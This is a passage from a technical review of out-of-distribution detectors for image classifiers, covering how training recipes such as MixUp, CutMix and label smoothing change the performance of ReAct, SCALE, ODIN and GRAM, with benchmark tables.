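All the comparisons above use networks that assign images to a fixed list of classes. For other models, Liang, Hou and colleagues' results with CLIP and Zhou and colleagues' theorem about dialogue requests are relevant to ODIN's temperature, but they give no reason to expect that perturbation or clipping also carries over.

CLIP divides each image vector by its length before comparing it with the vectors of the class names. Multiplying the activations by SCALE's factor before this division has no effect, because the division cancels it. Applied after the division, the factor acts as a separate temperature for each image. Clipping changes the direction of the vector, but CLIP's vectors also contain negative values, so a threshold chosen for a ResNet has no particular meaning for them.

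ODIN's perturbation has no direct equivalent for text. ODIN can change every pixel value in an image by 0.0014, but a sentence consists of separate words or word fragments, with no small step from one to the next. A detector could instead perturb the vectors a language model uses to represent these words or fragments. Researchers would then have to choose a new step size and test again whether familiar inputs respond more strongly than unfamiliar ones.

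## Effects of training recipe and type of unfamiliar input

The same detectors gave different results on the two versions of ViT-B/16, which suggests that training matters as well as architecture. Comparisons across architectures cannot separate the two, because a new architecture usually also changes the training recipe, capacity and typical activations. Krumpl and colleagues therefore varied only the recipe in their 2026 study, using ResNet-50s all trained on ImageNet-1K. If a detector gives different results on two of these networks, the difference must come from how they were trained, apart from random variation between runs.

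The study covers 56 networks. Fifteen use adversarial training, 22 are trained on altered or mixed images, 10 use recipes designed for high accuracy, and 7 use contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image. The other two are the standard ResNet-50 and a network whose spatial filters keep random weights. One of the 15 adversarial networks was trained with an attack of size zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Its average AUROC was within 0.2 points of the standard network's, so differences of several points are unlikely to be due to chance.

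Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight OOD sets in four categories. The near-OOD and far-OOD sets come from OpenOOD. The "extreme" category contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the synthetic category contains artificial test images from Bitterwolf and colleagues, which imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Krumpl and colleagues also retuned the detectors for the different recipes, using held-out ID and OOD images, because settings chosen on the standard network would have favoured it. They tried clipping percentiles from 70 to 99 for ReAct and percentiles from 65 to 95 for ASH and SCALE. For ODIN, they tried temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1000 with step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028. They did not try a step size of zero, which Huang and colleagues had found best on ImageNet, so their results may understate ODIN's performance.

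### Accuracy and detection

Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD images better. Many of them compared different architectures, and a larger network may do better at both because of its size. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that AUROC rises with accuracy only up to 76.19 per cent, the standard network's accuracy, and then declines slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.082 above it, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

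Most of the rise in AUROC with accuracy comes from adversarial training. Stronger attacks during training lowered both accuracy and average AUROC, down to 54.55 per cent and 70.62 respectively. Within the other groups of recipes, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was not significant.

Although the negative correlation is small, losses are large for particular recipes. The table gives averages, in per cent, over all 21 detectors and eight test sets.

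| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 | 45.87 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 | 69.05 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

Of the 26 networks more accurate than the standard one, only those trained with AutoAugment and AugMix had a higher average AUROC. Higher accuracy does not itself cause the decline, since the AutoAugment and MixUp networks are almost equally accurate but their AUROCs differ by more than 5 points, and the two timm recipes differ by 9 points at the same accuracy. The standard network ranks third of all 56, perhaps partly because researchers developed many of these detectors on it.

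Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether the detectors merely recognise images that the classifier gets wrong. The softmax score does so to a large extent. Its AUROC was 90.72 per cent when the ID images were correctly classified and 67.70 per cent when they were misclassified. GRAM, which compares activation statistics in many layers with those of training images, had an AUROC of about 89.7 per cent in both cases. Averaged over all detectors, the gap was about 10 points, but it almost disappeared on the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix.

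### Detectors that depend on the recipe

The decline above 76.19 per cent accuracy was large for ReAct and SCALE and negligible for generalised entropy and GRAM. ReAct, ASH and SCALE did best, or nearly best, on the standard network. When the training recipe changed, average AUROC fell by only 1.74 points for GRAM and 2.17 points for fDBD, which uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries.

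Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among its possible sources. The category of OOD data explained 34.22 per cent, the network 9.69 and the detector 7.08. The interaction between network and detector explained 21.05 per cent, more than their separate shares combined. An interaction means that how the detectors compare depends on the network. If detector A reaches 90 per cent on one network and 70 on another, and detector B does the reverse, both detectors and both networks average 80, so only the combination predicts the result. The shares depend on which training recipes the study included, and a collection with fewer unusual recipes would probably have shown a smaller interaction.

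SCALE nevertheless had the best mean rank of the 21 detectors over the 56 networks, at 5.15, compared with 6.54 for GRAM. A detector ranked at random would average 11. The paper's confidence intervals imply that SCALE's rank varied more between networks than GRAM's, with a standard deviation of about 4 places compared with less than 3. SCALE is therefore a good choice on average, but it may rank poorly on a particular network with an unusual training recipe.

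### Changes in the features

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation removes the activation pattern that clipping relies on. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training labels too closely. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Label smoothing spreads a little of the correct class's target probability across all classes. The TorchVision 2 training recipe combines all three with stronger augmentation and other changes.

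Label smoothing shows why the range of top logits narrows. With an ordinary label, the training loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves further above the others. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, a common value, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the logits is

$$\log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

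and a larger gap raises it. A very typical dog photograph, which might otherwise have had a gap of 15, loses much of its lead over unfamiliar images. Mixed labels have a similar effect on the two classes involved. For an image that is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent cat, the best gap between those two logits is only 0.85.

Krumpl and colleagues compared the penultimate activations of four networks. The last four rows of the next table give values relative to those of TorchVision 2. Activations below 0.001 count as near-zero, and the number of effective dimensions is the number of directions the features spread over. The FPR95s are percentages from an analysis with iNaturalist as the OOD set, and they probably follow OpenOOD's convention.

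| | Standard | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, top logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |
| Total variance | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Average feature length | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Share of near-zero activations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Effective dimensions | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1 |

The TorchVision 2 network has smaller features and far more near-zero activations than the standard network, and its top logits for ID and OOD images overlap more. "Compression" describes only part of this change, because TorchVision 2's features also spread over about twice as many effective dimensions.

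It is less certain that these changes cause ReAct's decline. Smaller activations alone should not stop clipping from working, because if training halved every activation, the 90th percentile would also halve, and ReAct would remove the same proportion of each activation as before. The pattern of activations across units must therefore also change. Plots of average activations show such a change, but only for four networks and one OOD set, and no experiment changes the pattern while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.

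The FPR95s also suggest that ReAct's decline had two different causes. Compared with the top logit, ReAct lowered FPR95 by 14 points on the standard network, 17 with MixUp and 12 with CutMix. This suggests that clipping still helped on the two networks trained with mixed images, and that much of ReAct's decline there came from already less informative logits. ReAct did worse than the top logit only with TorchVision 2, where its FPR95 was 11 points higher. ReAct normally uses the energy score, so this comparison does not exactly isolate the effect of clipping.

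RegMixup is further evidence that mixing images does not always ruin detection. It trains on mixed images as well as ordinary ones, rather than in place of them, and its average AUROC was only 0.9 points below the standard network's.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) includes a small comparison on CIFAR-100, using a joint error measure that covers both misclassified and OOD images (lower is better). On a ResNet-18 trained with CutMix, the far-OOD error was 427 for the softmax score, 417 for ReAct and 312 for a nearest-neighbour score. Clipping added little on that network, while distances between features remained useful, which agrees with the pattern on ImageNet.

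Krumpl and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on four ViT-B/16 networks, trained on ImageNet-1K alone with different recipes. The transformers were more accurate, but detection was no better. Methods that reshape activations again did much worse than on the standard ResNet-50, while the performance of GRAM and scores based on feature distances dropped less. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, whose signed activations already cause problems for pruning and rescaling.

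### Training a network for clipping

Training can also prepare a network for clipping. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) caps the product of each activation and its weight in the last layer, whereas ReAct caps the activation itself at the same value for every class. In the earlier cloth example, the first unit contributed 2 × 2.5 = 5 to the dog logit, and a cap of 2 would reduce this to 2. Because the cap is applied during training, the network has to learn to classify without relying on a few dominant contributions.

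The table shows the energy score's AUROC on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Cap applied | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| During detection only | 79.50 | 80.59 |
| During training only | 81.09 | 81.71 |
| During both | 81.25 | 82.17 |

Adding the cap after ordinary training made near-OOD detection worse. It may have improved far-OOD detection, but the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Training the network with the cap in place avoided the drop in near-OOD performance. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised near-OOD AUROC by 4 points and far-OOD AUROC by 3.3, but on ImageNet-200 the gains were only 0.02 and 0.6 points. The benefit of matching the training recipe to the detector therefore also depends on the dataset.

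### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

The next table gives each method's AUROC (%) on ordinary ResNets, by type of OOD image. Most of the figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The SCALE figures for ImageNet-200 come from the OpenOOD leaderboard, as Xu and Yang report it, and those for ImageNet-1K come from the original SCALE experiments.

| Method | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
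|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ODIN | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 81.9 | 92.3 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| SCALE | 84.8 | 94.0 | 81.4 | 96.5 |

ODIN, ReAct, ASH and SCALE all beat the softmax score on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, ODIN was worse than the softmax score on both datasets, and ReAct and ASH were worse on ImageNet-200. SCALE improved near-OOD AUROC on both datasets, but its near-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 was higher than the softmax score's, at 57.29 per cent compared with 54.82.

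An unfamiliar image that shares its features with a training class has little abnormal activation for clipping to remove. In the three-class example from the account of ReAct, with a clipping threshold of 1, a wolf might produce the activations (1.1, 0.9, 0.7), close to the dog photograph's (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). Clipping lowers the wolf's energy score from 4.96 to 4.79 and the dog's from 5.43 to 5.08, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.47 to 0.29.

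The same applies to ODIN's perturbation if the network responds similarly to both images. With gradient norms of 1500 for the dog and 1400 for the wolf, a step of 0.0012 widens the difference in their mean logit gaps by only 0.12, compared with 1.2 in the earlier example with norms of 1500 and 500. Shared features do not guarantee similar gradients, but ODIN's weak near-OOD results, such as its small gain on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, fit this explanation. SCALE may still separate such images because its factor depends on how an image's total activation is distributed over all the units, which can differ even when neither image has an unusual peak.

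*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found a similar contrast on networks trained with extra outlier images. On six common OOD sets, ReAct raised the top logit's average AUROC from 87.99 to 92.29 per cent, and cropped LSUN scenes accounted for about two thirds of the gain. On benchmarks where the unknown images show new classes in a similar style, ReAct lowered the average from 92.82 to 92.73. ODIN scored 3.7 points below the top logit on the first group of benchmarks and 2.6 points below it on the second.

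Performance also varies much more between test sets than with a detector's exact settings. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) tunes detectors on held-out classes. With 50 held-out classes, ReAct on MobileNet-v2 had an AUROC of 91.88 per cent on iNaturalist but 61.62 on SSB-hard, and ASH had 92.09 and 66.99. Using 100 or 150 classes instead changed ReAct's average AUROC over five test sets by at most about 0.2 points on MobileNet-v2 and about half a point on a ResNet-50.

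Some of the success on far-OOD images may have little to do with detecting new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares photographs of new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings. At similar distances from ImageNet-1K, detectors including ReAct and ASH-B flagged known classes in a new style more readily than new classes. The detectors also responded strongly to style changes when applied to untrained networks, which have not learned any classes. Across 13 architectures, many of the newer methods brought no practical benefit for detecting new classes.

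### Extreme and synthetic images

Images that look nothing like the training data are easier to detect on average, but results on them depend more on the training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found the lowest AUROCs on near-OOD images, but the 56 networks often differed most on the extreme and synthetic sets. When they left the near-OOD sets out of the variance analysis, the share of variance explained by the OOD category fell from 34 to about 7 per cent, and the share explained by the interaction between network and detector rose from 21 to about 34 per cent. Near-OOD images are hard for almost every combination of network and detector, so including them makes the combination appear to matter less than it does on other images.

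A detector that works on natural photographs can therefore fail on a plain digit or the output of a broken sensor. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layers may discard the simple visual properties that would mark such images as unfamiliar. GRAM, which also reads earlier layers, was more stable on these sets. This agrees with the earlier finding that adaptive temperature scaling detected house numbers best with shallow layers. However, Krumpl and colleagues did not test the explanation by moving ReAct or SCALE to an earlier layer.

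These artificial images test accidental failures rather than attacks, and inputs deliberately optimised against such scores can pass as familiar.
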